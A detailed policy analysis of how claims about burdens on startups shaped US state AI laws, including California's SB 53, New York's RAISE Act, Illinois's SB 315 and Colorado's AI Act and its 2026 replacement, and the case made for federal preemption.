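SB 53 has two tiers, according to the enacted text in *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) from AGORA, an online archive of AI laws. A company that has never trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10^26 FLOPs is not a "frontier developer" and has no duties under the law. Nearly every startup that pays for access to a model or downloads one is therefore exempt.

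Companies that fine-tune someone else's model are probably outside the law too. The 10^26 figure includes the computing power used for the original training run, but the definition of a frontier developer is based on how much computing power "the person has used, or intends to use". A startup that spends $200,000 fine-tuning a very large open-weight model has used far less than 10^26 operations itself.

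A frontier developer with revenue of $500 million or less has a short list of duties. When it releases a new frontier model, it must publish:

- its website address and a way to contact it;
- the release date;
- the languages the model supports and the kinds of output it produces;
- the intended uses and any general restrictions on use.

Most developers already put this information in a model card, which the law accepts. Smaller developers must also report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or to a suitable authority within 24 hours if lives are at immediate risk. They may not make materially false statements about catastrophic risk or retaliate against safety staff who report dangers. The law's civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation applies only to large frontier developers, though whistleblowers can sue smaller ones.

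A large frontier developer must do all this and also write, publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risks. It must publish summaries of its risk assessments and regularly send the state summaries of the risks from models it uses internally. The revenue test includes the revenue of affiliates under common control, so a startup controlled by a large company cannot avoid these duties by having low revenue of its own. The test uses revenue from the previous calendar year, which gives a fast-growing company some time to prepare.

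SB 53 leaves out most of SB 1047's demanding requirements, even for the largest companies. It does not require a shutdown capability or an outside audit, ban the release of dangerous models, or make operators of computing clusters check their customers. According to Senator Scott Wiener's office, the law creates no new liability for harm caused by AI systems.

### What startups were promised

SB 53 also kept CalCompute, the public computing cluster that Engine had supported even while opposing SB 1047. Encode (2025), one of the bill's sponsors, wrote in August that the cluster would make computing power more accessible to universities and startups. At the committee hearing on 11 September, transcribed by CalMatters, Teri Olle of Economic Security California Action compared Stanford's 300 specialised AI chips with Microsoft's 1.8 million and said that startups and academic institutions were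 falling behind.

SB 53 does not guarantee startups access to CalCompute, the computing cluster it proposes. It creates a 14-member consortium to write a plan for the cluster by the start of 2027, after which the consortium dissolves. Universities and national laboratories get four seats and labour organisations get three, but no seat is reserved for a startup. The plan must recommend who would get to use the cluster. None of these provisions take effect until the legislature funds them, and Transformer called the cluster "likely unfeasible". CalCompute may eventually help small companies, but it did not offset any of their costs when SB 53 passed.

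### New York's first version and its replacement

The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 covered developers that had spent more than $100 million on computing power for training, whatever their revenue, according to Transformer's *An intense battle over the RAISE Act is entering its final stretch*. A young company with no sales could therefore be covered if it had spent that much. Transformer gives the example of Safe Superintelligence, led by OpenAI's former chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever.

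The bill kept more of SB 1047 than SB 53 did. It barred developers from releasing a model if their own tests found an unreasonable risk of critical harm, and it required their safety plans to describe reasonable protections in detail. Fines could reach $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones.

The AI Alliance, which promotes open AI development, warned that the bill applied to developers who spent more than $5 million on a frontier model or on a model distilled from one. Many well-funded startups could afford to spend that much on distillation. But Transformer reports that a developer's total training costs also had to exceed $100 million. If so, a startup that spent $6 million on distillation and nothing else would have had no duties under the bill.

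In New York, a governor can negotiate changes to a bill that has already passed. Governor Kathy Hochul marked up RAISE in December to bring it close to SB 53, according to Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul proposes major changes to AI bill* (2025). She signed it later that month, and legislators made the changes through a separate bill, S.8828. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) explains that the amended act uses the same computing and revenue thresholds as SB 53.

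The amendment mattered to companies that had spent more than $100 million on training but earned less than $500 million a year. These companies are young but hardly typical of the startups that the bill's opponents described. Neither version covered a startup that fine-tunes Llama, so the amendment made no direct difference to such a company.

### Illinois brings back the audit

Governor JB Pritzker of Illinois signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) describes it as based largely on the California and New York laws. The law uses the same two thresholds, and Greenberg Traurig's *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026) notes that most of its obligations apply to developers with more than $500 million in revenue.

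Unlike the other two laws, SB 315 requires large frontier developers to hire outside auditors, starting in 2028, to check each year that they follow their own safety plans. SB 1047 also included annual audits. An early version of SB 53 would have required them from 2030, but legislators removed that requirement.

California returned to independent checks in September 2026, when Newsom signed SB 813. The law sets up a framework for third-party assessments of AI systems, according to *Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, from Senator Jerry McNerney's office.

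The hypothetical startup from the comparison of SB 1047's versions shows how the treatment of smaller developers changed. It has no revenue and spends $150 million on computing power to train one model, enough to pass 10^26 FLOPs at the assumed price.

| Law | Who has the heaviest duties | What the startup must do |
|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, final text | Any developer of a covered model | Everything Google must do, including annual audits |
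| SB 53 | Frontier developers with over $500 million in revenue | Publish basic facts about the model, report incidents, protect whistleblowers |
| RAISE, as passed | Developers that have spent over $100 million on training | Everything Google must do |
| RAISE, as amended | Same as SB 53 | Lighter duties than Google |
| SB 315 | Same as SB 53 | Lighter duties than Google, and no audit |

### Did the opposition ease?

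If opponents of SB 1047 objected mainly to its burden on small firms, their opposition should have weakened once later laws put almost no burden on those firms. Public opposition did weaken in California. AI News' *California's new AI safety law* (2025) calls the opposition to SB 53 "muted" compared with the campaign against SB 1047. The Assembly committee's September analysis lists nine organisations that opposed SB 53 or wanted it amended, and Andreessen Horowitz, Y Combinator and Engine are not among them. Engine did write to the legislature against AB 412, which would have made AI developers track the copyrighted works in their training data. That bill could have directly imposed costs on startups, so opposing it fits Engine's stated concern.

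Andreessen Horowitz kept paying lobbyists to oppose SB 53, and its head of government affairs, Collin McCune, criticised the bill in the press. He said its "biggest danger" was the precedent of states leading on AI, which would create "50 compliance regimes that startups don't have the resources to navigate", according to Industry Insider — California. After Newsom signed it, McCune warned that the law "risks squeezing out startups", Fortune (2025) reported. This warning is hard to reconcile with the law's text, because SB 53 applies only to companies with a training run of more than 10^26 FLOPs, and the smallest of these mainly have to publish a page of basic facts.

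It is also hard to tell why the public campaign was quieter. SB 53 exempted smaller developers from most duties, but it dropped the audits and the threat of liability for catastrophes, which had worried large companies. Either change may have reduced the opposition.

New York is a better test because RAISE, as passed, left out nearly every startup and still met a large campaign in their name. In May, a group of venture investors wrote to legislative leaders about the bill's effect on innovation, according to Empire Report's *New York Investors Raise Concerns with AI Legislation* (2025). In June, Tech:NYC (2025), which represents New York's technology industry, said that RAISE and several other bills would impose heavy burdens, especially on "startups and smaller companies". Bloomberg Law's *Venture Capitalists Lead Lobbying Against State AI Safety Bills* (2025) reported that by August, Andreessen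 Horowitz and Y Combinator were backing a lobbying effort for a veto.

The American Innovators Network, a lobbying group backed by Andreessen Horowitz, was especially active in opposing New York's AI bills. In a memo to legislators quoted in City & State New York's *'Little tech' lobby starts campaign against AI regulation bills* (2025), the group said that it supports "thoughtful regulation of genuinely high-risk AI applications" but that these bills went much further. Transformer found lobbying contracts worth more than $250,000 and over $100,000 in digital advertising against RAISE and other New York bills. Google showed the group's advertisements against RAISE more than six million times. On its campaign page, *Protect New York's Tech Economy*, the group warned of "crushing costs on startups" and asked readers to demand a veto.

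Bores said he sent drafts of RAISE to the top AI companies it would affect before introducing it, and that some gave him substantial comments. He complained to Transformer that Californian venture capital groups had declined to propose specific changes and then spent money to defeat the bill. Bores is not a neutral source, but Wiener made a similar complaint about Andreessen Horowitz and Y Combinator in 2024.

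Opposition eased after Hochul's amendments made the law gentler on some young companies. Tech:NYC thanked her and called New York "a national model for responsible and balanced AI policy". In its *AIN Statement on RAISE Act*, the American Innovators Network thanked her for amendments that "recognize the unique needs of Little Tech". But the companies that benefited directly were those spending more than $100 million on training, so if the network meant them, its definition of Little Tech included some of the best-funded startups in the world.

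### The objections that remained

The American Innovators Network still criticized both laws. In *“Little Tech” Responds to Governor Newsom Signing SB 53 Into Law* (2025), it objected to "regulating AI at the model level" and predicted a patchwork of state rules that would hurt Little Tech. It similarly said the amended RAISE Act would give small developers more state rules to navigate.

This objection concerns the number of states that regulate AI, so no exemption in a state law can satisfy it. It is also a weak account of what these laws require. A startup below 10^26 FLOPs has no duties under any of the three laws, so three are no more of a burden to it than one. At most, it has to learn that it isn't covered, which takes little effort for a company that knows it has never trained a frontier model.

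For companies above the threshold, the three laws overlap a good deal. DLA Piper's *The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026) describes their scope and substance as "very similar", apart from Illinois's audit requirement. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* (2026) calls them "essentially a national framework". A developer must still deal with separate state offices, and a large one must pay for the Illinois audit, but these burdens fall much more on companies the size of OpenAI than on startups.

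McCune's point about precedent deserves more weight. Another state could copy the idea of a frontier law but set a threshold low enough to cover ordinary startups. SB 53 could also cover more companies as computing becomes cheaper, a risk that Orrick's *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) calls "scope creep". The California department that reviews the definitions each year is instructed to keep the heaviest duties for well-resourced developers, and only the legislature can adopt its recommendations. So far the precedent has helped startups, since New York moved to California's thresholds and Illinois copied them.

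Opponents also continued to worry about open-weight models. The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA) asked Hochul to reject RAISE because it would hold developers responsible for how others use their models, which the association said would especially harm the public models that startups build on. Exempting small developers does not address this objection, because it concerns the models that large developers release. In California, the association joined the Chamber of Commerce and TechNet, another trade group, in asking legislators to state that a developer's duties do not extend to models that unrelated companies have substantially modified. This concern was narrower than the 2024 predictions that open source would collapse, and the groups had less to fear because SB 53 had dropped the ban on releases.

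In the same California letter, these three trade groups objected to SB 53's exemption for smaller developers. They wrote that the bill should "focus on model risk, not developer size", citing DeepSeek and the working group's warning, and they had made the same point about SB 1047. CCIA was opposing another state's bill partly to protect startups while asking California to stop exempting small developers. These positions are consistent if CCIA wanted light rules for every developer of a powerful model, but its position in California would have imposed more requirements on some startups.

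### Why the laws became narrower

The startup argument had some documented influence. At the September hearing, Diane Dixon, a Republican member of the Assembly, asked Wiener whether the bill would miss dangerous developers with less than $500 million in revenue. He answered that "we don't want to place the same obligations on startups" as on Google, Meta or OpenAI, and that some people would say startups lacked the resources. The legislature also wrote into SB 53 that it wanted to avoid "burdening smaller companies behind the frontier". It added that these companies' models might become dangerous later and require another law, which partly acknowledges Newsom's point in the veto message.

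This shows that legislators accepted the argument, but they did not necessarily get it from the investors. Wiener had already tried to exempt startups from SB 1047 before Y Combinator sent its letter. In August 2025, when SB 53 still let the attorney general redefine which developers it covered, Encode pointed out that he could include only "well-resourced" developers at the frontier. Anthropic also praised the exemptions for smaller companies. It was the only major AI company that publicly supported the bill before Newsom signed it, according to Axios' *Newsom signs major California AI bill* (2025).

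The origin of the $500 million threshold is less clear. It was $100 million until shortly before the bill passed. The Assembly committee writes that legislators raised it, among other changes, "to address opposition concerns", without saying whose. Adam Billen of Encode told the hearing that the final amendments came from negotiations with the governor's administration and others to address concerns about large developers, and that they also added requirements for small ones. The last round of changes thus benefited a frontier developer with $200 million in revenue, but gave one with no revenue a few transparency duties when it previously had none.

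Most of the late changes eased the law for large companies. The committee lists thirteen, only two of which depend on a developer's revenue. Others removed the audits, cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million and kept assessments of internal models out of public view. The working group's report cannot explain why the audits were removed, because they matched the group's emphasis on independent evaluation, as the committee notes. Industry pressure is a more likely cause, although the committee does not say which company or association asked for that change.

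On 11 August, OpenAI's head of global affairs, Chris Lehane, wrote to Newsom asking him to treat developers as complying with California's rules if they signed the EU's code of practice for AI models or a safety agreement with a federal agency. The enacted law lets a state office accept compliance with an equivalent federal rule, but only for incident reporting. That provision might reflect OpenAI's letter or just a wish to avoid duplicate reports. The committee's analysis does not connect it to the letter.

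The connection between lobbying and the changes is closer in New York. Axios reports that AI companies and startups had urged Hochul to make RAISE more like SB 53, and she did. Bloomberg Government's *Big Tech Spends Big on NY AI Regulation Lobbying* (2025) also names RAISE as a bill on which Alphabet and Meta had concentrated their lobbying spending. Large and small companies were asking for much the same thing, so it is impossible to tell from the outcome whose request mattered. Hochul also had a finished text from California, which another Democratic governor had signed without driving the large developers into open revolt.

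By the time Illinois took up SB 315, no one had to campaign to exempt smaller developers from the heaviest duties. Its legislators took the revenue threshold from the two existing laws and added the audit requirement that California had removed. The audit applied only to companies with more than $500 million in revenue, so startups did not have to pay for one. The American Innovators Network still criticised the bill.

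## How small-business claims changed Colorado's AI Act

Unlike the frontier laws, Colorado's AI Act of 2024 could impose duties on a startup that had never trained a model, so the complaint that it would burden small firms had a basis in the law's text.

Colorado's *Senate Bill 24-205* (2024) regulated "high-risk" AI systems, which made a "consequential decision" or were a substantial factor in one. These were decisions about education, jobs, lending, essential government services, health care, housing, insurance and legal services. A system was a substantial factor if its output helped someone make the decision and could change the result. The law therefore covered software that only scored job applicants and left the choice to a recruiter.

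The act was meant to prevent "algorithmic discrimination", which it defined as unlawful differential treatment or impact based on characteristics such as race, sex, age or disability. The word "impact" meant a firm might be held responsible for biased results it had not intended.

### Duties on developers and deployers

A developer had to use reasonable care to protect people from foreseeable discrimination. It had to give its customers documents describing the system's uses, training data, limitations and testing for bias, and the information they needed for their own assessments. It also had to publish a summary on its website. If it learned that its system had probably caused discrimination, it had 90 days to tell the state's attorney general and every customer it knew of.

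Deployers had the same duty of reasonable care but more paperwork. They needed a risk management programme, an impact assessment for each system at least once a year, a yearly check for discrimination and a website statement of their own. They had to tell people beforehand that AI would play a part in a decision. Anyone who received an unfavourable decision was entitled to the main reasons, a chance to correct wrong data and an appeal, with human review if technically feasible.

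These duties applied to businesses of any size. State privacy laws, by contrast, usually apply only to businesses above a certain revenue or number of consumers, according to *The Colorado AI Act* by IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. IAPP considers the difference reasonable in a law about discrimination.

The law did, however, exempt some small deployers from the risk programme, the impact assessments, the yearly check and the website statement. To qualify, a deployer had to meet all of these conditions for as long as it used the system:

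- It employed fewer than 50 people, counted as full-time equivalents.
- It did not train the system on its own data.
- It used the system only for purposes the developer had disclosed.
- The system's continued learning relied on data from other sources.
- It gave consumers any suitable impact assessment it had received from the developer.

The condition about continued learning was badly drafted. Read literally, it required the system to keep learning from someone else's data, so a firm whose software never changed might not have qualified. A court would probably have treated it only as a ban on learning from the firm's own data.

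The exemption also gave growing firms no time to adjust, so a firm that went from 49 employees to 50 would have needed a risk programme and an impact assessment at once. Trebbi and colleagues found that compliance takes the largest share of wages at firms with around 500 employees, which suggests that such growing firms had more to fear than the smallest ones.

### A 30-person firm and a 12-person startup

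A Denver building firm with 30 employees that buys software to rank job applicants would qualify for the exemption if it used the software as sold. It would still have to use reasonable care and tell applicants about the software. If 200 people applied for five jobs, it would also have to give the 195 it rejected an explanation and the chance to appeal. The software could probably draft the explanations, but reviewing many appeals would be hard for a firm with no personnel department.

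The firm could easily lose the exemption by training the software on records of its past hires. It would then be using its own data and would need the full risk programme. It might even become a developer, because the law's definition included anyone who deliberately changed an AI system in a way that created a new foreseeable risk of discrimination. This risk is realistic because past hiring records can contain bias. However, the firm would not have had to write a developer's documentation for software that only it used.

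Suppose the seller of the software is a startup with 12 employees that pays OpenAI for access to its model. The startup is a developer because it built a system for ranking applicants, even though it did not train the underlying model. The exemption for businesses with fewer than 50 employees applied only to deployers, so the startup would have had the same duties as a software company with thousands of employees.

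Some of these duties would have been awkward for a startup in this position. It would have had to summarise the kinds of data used to train its system, but it would have known only what OpenAI had disclosed about the model. It would also have had to explain how it had tested for discrimination, which requires data on applicants of different races, ages and so on. A new company may not have such data.

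Writing the documents is largely a fixed cost, so it would have been a bigger burden for the startup than for a large competitor. Proper testing for bias could cost much more.

There was still a reason to cover the startup. If it sold its software to a few large employers, a bias in the rankings could affect tens of thousands of applicants, however few people wrote the software.

### Two years of failed revisions

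A senator introduced the bill on 10 April 2024, less than a month before the session ended, and Governor Jared Polis signed it on 17 May. According to xAI's *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026), which challenges the law in court, Polis wrote in his signing statement that differing state rules could "hamper innovation and deter competition in an open market". He also objected that the law, unlike most laws against discrimination, regulated the results of using AI "regardless of intent". He urged legislators to "significantly improve" the law before it took effect, as Forman, Glasser and Shah report in *Colorado's Historic SB 24-205 Concerning Consumer Protections in Interactions with AI*.

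Business groups had opposed the bill before the governor signed it. The US Chamber of Commerce warned that it could harm useful applications of AI, and Chamber of Progress, a technology trade group, testified that it would stifle innovation. The Consumer Technology Association had similar concerns. In its complaint, xAI also cites a news article about organisations that wanted a veto because they thought the bill would hurt small businesses. None of the warnings quoted in the complaint includes an estimate of the cost to a small firm, though one would have helped xAI's case.

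The law's sponsors defended it on behalf of consumers. *Colorado Passes First-in-the-Nation Artificial Intelligence Consumer Protection Law* (2024), a press release from one sponsor, Manny for Colorado, said the law set "reasonable standards for transparency and accountability in AI". This statement does not establish how many people in Colorado biased software had harmed. xAI pointed out that the legislature had made no findings about algorithmic discrimination, and the act contains none. Without figures for the harm or the cost, it was difficult to judge whether the duties were worth imposing on a 12-person company.

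Within a month of signing the law, Polis promised in a joint statement with Attorney General Phil Weiser and Robert Rodriguez, the bill's main Senate sponsor, to revise it and reduce its unintended consequences. But an attempt to revise it failed in spring 2025. On 5 May, Polis and Weiser joined a US senator, two members of Congress and the mayor of Denver in asking legislators to postpone the law until January 2027. They feared the law would stifle innovation and drive business out of the state. All six were Democrats, so pressure to change the law came from inside the party that had passed it.

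That request also failed, and Polis called a special session for August. Just before the session, Weiser called the law "really problematic" and said it needed fixing. As introduced in the session, SB 25B-004 would have replaced most of the law with lighter transparency rules. The version that passed only delayed the law's start from 1 February to 30 June 2026, and Polis signed it on 28 August, according to Workforce Bulletin's *Colorado's Historic SB 24-205 Concerning Consumer Protections in Interactions with AI*.

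Polis convened a working group in October 2025, but nobody had introduced a new bill to amend the law by the time xAI sued in April 2026.

### The suits by xAI and the Justice Department

xAI, one of Andreessen Horowitz's investments, sued Weiser in federal court on 9 April 2026. Jenner & Block's *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act* summarises its four arguments: the law violated freedom of speech, burdened commerce between states, was too vague and denied people equal protection.

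xAI based its speech argument on the law's definition of algorithmic discrimination, which exempted the use of AI to increase diversity or redress past discrimination. It argued that the state was therefore favouring one side of a political controversy, and that compliance would force the company to change the answers given by its model, Grok. Its commerce argument was that the law applied wherever an AI system affected a Colorado resident. xAI is headquartered in California and has no office in Colorado.

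To bring the suit, xAI had to show that the law affected it, which gave the company a reason to interpret the law broadly. It claimed that Grok was a high-risk system because customers could use it to screen CVs or process mortgages. xAI's consumer terms already prohibited automated decisions about jobs, credit or housing, but its terms for business customers did not expressly ban them.

None of xAI's four arguments depended on company size. But when the federal government asked to join the case later that month, its lawyers wrote that the law's "policy, assessment, and disclosure requirements" would "disproportionately burden small businesses and start-ups" (Colorado Sun, 2026).

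This claim was only partly right. The required policies and assessments applied to deployers, and those with fewer than 50 employees were exempt if they met the other conditions. Small deployers still had to make disclosures to the people affected, and small developers had to document their systems. The claim was therefore fair for the 12-person startup, exaggerated for the 30-person firm, and reasonable for a firm of 60, which was just too large for the exemption.

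The claim was also not central to the government's legal case. The Justice Department said in its press release that it was challenging the law under the Equal Protection Clause because the law required companies to prevent unintentional differences in outcomes while permitting some discrimination in favour of diversity. A court could rule on that argument without deciding whether startups could afford to comply.

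Weiser then agreed not to enforce the law for the time being. Cole, in *Trump's DOJ joins xAI suit against Colorado AI law*, reports that Weiser and xAI jointly requested a standstill. Chief Judge Daniel Domenico granted it within hours, along with the federal government's request to join the suit. Scace (2026), in *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law*, instead describes a temporary restraining order issued on 27 April. The difference matters because a judge normally issues such an order against a state's wishes only if the challenger has a good chance of winning. If Cole's account is right, the standstill was not evidence that the law was unconstitutional.

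### What replaced the law

Rodriguez also sponsored the replacement, SB 26-189, which moved even faster than the original. Legislators introduced it on 1 May and passed it by 9 May, according to FastDemocracy's *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026). Polis signed it on 14 May. CBS News' *Colorado governor signs new AI regulation bill to replace 2024 law* describes broad support from both parties.

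The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) covers technology that processes personal data and materially influences a consequential decision. It drops legal services from the list of areas where decisions count as consequential, and it excludes tools that only summarise information for a person to review. The law would usually exclude a tool that condenses CVs but would still cover one that ranks applicants.

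The table compares the main duties. "Small deployers" means those that met the conditions of the old exemption.

| Duty | 2024 law | 2026 law |
|---|---|---|
| Reasonable care to prevent discrimination | All developers and deployers | Removed |
| Documents for customers | Developers: uses, training data, limitations, bias testing and safeguards | Developers: uses, training data as far as known, limitations and instructions |
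| News of changes to a system | Developers update a public statement | Developers notify deployers |
| Website statement about systems and risks | Developers, and deployers except small ones | Removed |
| Reports of discrimination to the attorney general | All developers and deployers | Removed |
| Risk programme, impact assessments and yearly check | Deployers except small ones | Removed |
| Notice before a decision | All deployers, directly to the person where possible | All deployers, but a prominent public notice is enough |
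| Explanation of an unfavourable decision | All deployers: main reasons, AI's role and data used | All deployers, within 30 days: the decision and AI's role, with more on request |
| Human review | If technically feasible | If commercially reasonable |
| Record-keeping | Deployers except small ones keep impact assessments | All developers and deployers keep records of compliance for three years |

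DLA Piper's *Colorado pulls back on AI regulation* (2026) explains that the state abolished the affirmative duty to use reasonable care to prevent algorithmic discrimination. Discrimination is still illegal, and a rejected applicant can sue under Colorado's older discrimination laws, but must first suspect that something went wrong. Under the 2024 law, the employer was supposed to look for bias before anyone complained.

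Enforcement also became gentler. The 2024 law gave companies a defence if they found and fixed a violation themselves and followed a recognised risk framework. Under the new law, the attorney general must usually offer a company 60 days to correct a violation before suing. This requirement expires in 2030 and does not cover companies that knowingly or repeatedly break the law. The legislature budgeted $46,190 for the law's first year, which funds less than half of one full-time post, so frequent investigations of small firms seem unlikely.

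The new law applies to decisions made from 1 January 2027. In May 2026, Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) noted that xAI's suit was still pending and could delay the law.

### Large firms gained too

SB 26-189 gives special treatment to certain sectors but contains no exemption based on a company's revenue or number of employees. Holland & Knight (2026) lists accommodations for health care organisations, insurers, lenders, educational institutions and makers of regulated medical devices. Some of these are small, but many are very large.

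The old exemption had already spared the 30-person firm the most demanding duties on deployers. The firm's notices are now simpler and it no longer has to report discrimination to the state, but it must keep records for three years, which the 2024 law did not require of it. An employer with 3,000 staff gains much more, because it no longer needs a risk programme or yearly impact assessments. The 2024 law required these only of larger deployers and of small ones that did not meet the exemption's conditions.

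The change is a real improvement for the 12-person startup, which no longer has to publish a statement about its risks or document its bias testing, and has to describe training data only as far as it knows. The startup may well save more relative to its revenue than any large company. But it must still write documentation and tell customers about important updates, because the law plainly covers products sold for ranking applicants.

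A large developer of general-purpose models can avoid the law's duties more easily. The law excludes a chatbot if nobody markets or intends it for consequential decisions and its terms prohibit such uses. A component supplier is not a developer if it does not know that the component has become part of a covered system. OpenAI would therefore probably have no duties if the startup used its model for hiring without telling it. xAI's consumer terms already prohibited such uses, but its business customers used Grok to help make decisions in fields such as health care, so the law might still cover xAI for those uses.

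One new provision could help small companies in negotiations. It voids contract terms that make one party pay for the other's unlawful discrimination in these decisions. A large employer cannot require the startup to cover all the employer's liability as a condition of buying the software, and a large software company cannot impose such a term on the 30-person firm. In a discrimination case, the court divides responsibility between developer and deployer by each one's share of the fault.

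### Would a wider exemption have been enough?

Legislators could have answered the complaint about small firms more narrowly by extending the 50-employee exemption to developers. They could also have given growing firms a year to comply after they outgrew the exemption. The 12-person startup would then have had no documentation duties, while large employers would still have assessed their systems every year.

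Such an exemption might have helped startups less than it appears. A large employer would still have needed information about the software for its impact assessment and would probably have demanded it in the contract. If a startup could not provide that information, the employer might have bought from a bigger company. The state could have reduced this problem by publishing standard forms that small developers could fill in cheaply.

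An exemption for small companies also risked excusing a tiny company whose software affected many people. The law could have prevented that with a limit on the number of decisions, for example by exempting developers with fewer than 50 employees unless their systems had assessed more than 10,000 people in the past year. A startup would then have taken on the duties as its product spread, when it would normally have had more revenue to pay for them.

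But no exemption for small firms would have satisfied the law's most powerful critics, because their objections would also have applied to a law that covered only large companies. Polis objected to differing state rules and to liability for unintended results. xAI objected to the law's effect on Grok, and the Justice Department objected to its treatment of diversity.

It is hard to credit the rewrite mainly to small business. Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026) traces the changes to a bipartisan legislative committee, formed amid broader concern about overregulation. It mentions the Trump administration's efforts to override state laws and the EU's agreement to delay parts of its own AI Act. The lawsuit and the approaching 30 June deadline probably added urgency, since legislators who had failed to agree for two years passed the replacement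 within a month of the suit.

Small firms were right that the 2024 law was flawed, because it exempted small companies that used AI but not small companies that made it. Legislators fixed this by reducing the duties of companies of every size. As a result, a job applicant rejected by an employer with 5,000 staff is no longer protected by a yearly check for bias, which that employer could easily have afforded.

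## How the startup argument was used for federal preemption

Colorado's legislators could change only their own state's law, so a startup that sells software across the country might still face different AI rules in the other 49 states. The usual startup argument for federal preemption is that complying with fifty sets of rules costs a small firm more than complying with one, and that Congress should therefore displace the state laws.

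The argument extends the point about fixed costs. Suppose a startup with $1 million in revenue spends $50,000 a year to comply with the first state's law and $5,000 for each further state whose rules differ slightly. Ten states would cost it $95,000, or 9.5 percent of its revenue. A competitor with $1 billion in revenue might pay the same amount, which is less than 0.01 percent of its revenue. A single national law costing $50,000 would save the startup $45,000 a year. The argument works only if the state laws apply to the startup and differ enough that complying with one is not enough to comply with the rest.

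*Setting the Agenda for Global AI Leadership* (Perault, 2025), published in February 2025, is Andreessen Horowitz's fullest version of the startup argument. Matt Perault, the firm's head of AI policy, wrote that large platforms may have thousands of lawyers while some startups do not have one working full-time. A startup that has to change its product for a new state law must also take engineers away from building the product. He concluded that patchworks of state laws may burden large platforms but "have the power to cripple Little Tech". He wanted Congress to regulate how companies design and build models, and states to enforce their existing laws, such as those on fraud and civil rights. He also raised the option of a temporary moratorium on state regulation.

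Perault's main example does not fit his proposal. He imagined a messaging company that has to offer one version of its product in Florida and another in California. State laws on products could cause that problem, but he wanted Congress to preempt state laws on models, and those laws rarely apply to a startup that builds on someone else's model.

In late 2025 the firm turned the argument into a nine-point plan, *A Roadmap for Federal AI Legislation*. Congress would take the lead on regulating model development, and states would keep their power to regulate harmful uses in areas such as consumer protection, children's safety and mental health. Developers of base models would have to disclose who built a model, when they released it, what period its training data covers, its intended uses, the languages and kinds of input and output it supports, and its terms of use. Less powerful models would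 be exempt.

This list is very close to what SB 53 requires of frontier developers with $500 million or less in revenue. Andreessen Horowitz had warned that SB 53 might squeeze out startups, yet it proposed much the same disclosures for a federal law. Its remaining objection was mostly that a state had imposed them. The plan also included a national institute to give small companies access to computing power and data, which would help many startups more directly than preemption would.

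Engine was more specific about which laws affect startups. In *How 2025 state legislative sessions grew the AI patchwork* (2025), it pointed to state laws on chatbots and to new California rules on automated decisions, which the state's own agency expected to cost startups tens of thousands of dollars at first and more each year. Its complaint about SB 53 was milder and indirect. It said the law would add "cost and uncertainty to model development", though less than SB 1047 would have. In *Startup News Digest 06/26/26* (2026), Engine listed four factors that it said determine a startup's obligations, none of them related to the size of a training run: where the startup is based, where its users are, what features it offers and what industry it is in.

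### How many state laws bind a ten-person company?

The trade association CCIA supports the patchwork argument by citing 1,134 state AI bills introduced in 2025 and 131 enacted. CCIA's *$600 Billion AI Abundance Dividend from Federal Preemption of State Laws* (2025) takes these numbers from a National Conference of State Legislatures list last updated on 10 July, so the 131 do not include SB 53, which Newsom signed in September. CCIA called all 131 "AI regulatory bills" but did not work out how many regulate private companies.

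*2025 Enacted AI Laws* (2025), a slightly later count by MultiState, which tracks legislation for businesses, found that 110 of 136 new laws put no mandates on private developers or deployers. Of these 110, 65 dealt with deepfakes, 19 restricted only the public sector and 26 contained no mandates at all, such as laws that set up study groups. Of the 26 laws that did put mandates on private developers or deployers, 15 applied to deployers in a particular field, such as health insurance, food delivery or public utilities.

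Other counts differ because trackers define an AI bill differently. *The State of State AI* (Gluck, Do and Rice, 2025) left out bills that merely mention AI and found 210 that could affect private companies, of which about 9 percent passed. *Debunking The Deregulators* (Winters and Weiland, 2025) cites a database with 219 new laws and a tracker limited to general rules for private companies, which listed 56 bills and six laws. The number of laws in the patchwork can therefore vary more than thirtyfold depending on the tracker.

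A ten-person startup that sells lawyers a contract-review tool would have to find and read MultiState's 26 laws, but it probably would not have to change much to comply. SB 53 would not apply to it. A Texas law would forbid it to use AI for unlawful discrimination or to encourage crime. A California law would bar it from arguing in its defense in court that its AI had caused the harm autonomously. If the tool had a chatbot, Maine might require the startup to tell customers that they were not talking to a person.

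By contrast, a ten-person startup that offers a therapy chatbot would have to offer different products in different states and stay out of some altogether, much as Perault described. Illinois requires anyone offering therapy to be a licensed professional, and Nevada bars AI from providing mental health care. Utah permits mental health chatbots but restricts advertising and the sale of users' data, and gives companies a legal defence if they adopt certain safety policies. California and New York require AI companions to have procedures for users who talk about harming themselves.

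Even here, the startup's greatest difficulty is that two states effectively prohibit its product. The number of laws is a smaller part of the problem. A single national law with the same prohibition would be uniform, but it would put the startup out of business.

Counting bills can also understate the burden. These totals omit California's rules on automated decisions because they came from an agency. Crenshaw, of the US Chamber of Commerce, cites a projection that the rules will cost businesses over half a billion dollars. But the rules are based on California's privacy law, which exempts many small businesses.

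CCIA predicted that states would keep passing two or three AI laws a year, each in conflict with others, until innovation slowed "to a crawl". But CSMaP's *State Technology Policy Report 2025* (2025) found that all of the dozens of broad algorithmic discrimination bills introduced that year had failed. Engine reports that Virginia's governor, Glenn Youngkin, vetoed one because it would put an "especially onerous burden on smaller firms and startups". The startup argument can therefore sometimes prevent a patchwork by persuading state politicians, without action by Congress. In 2026, however, Connecticut enacted a broad AI law, SB 5, after CCIA had asked for a veto, Broadband Breakfast reports.

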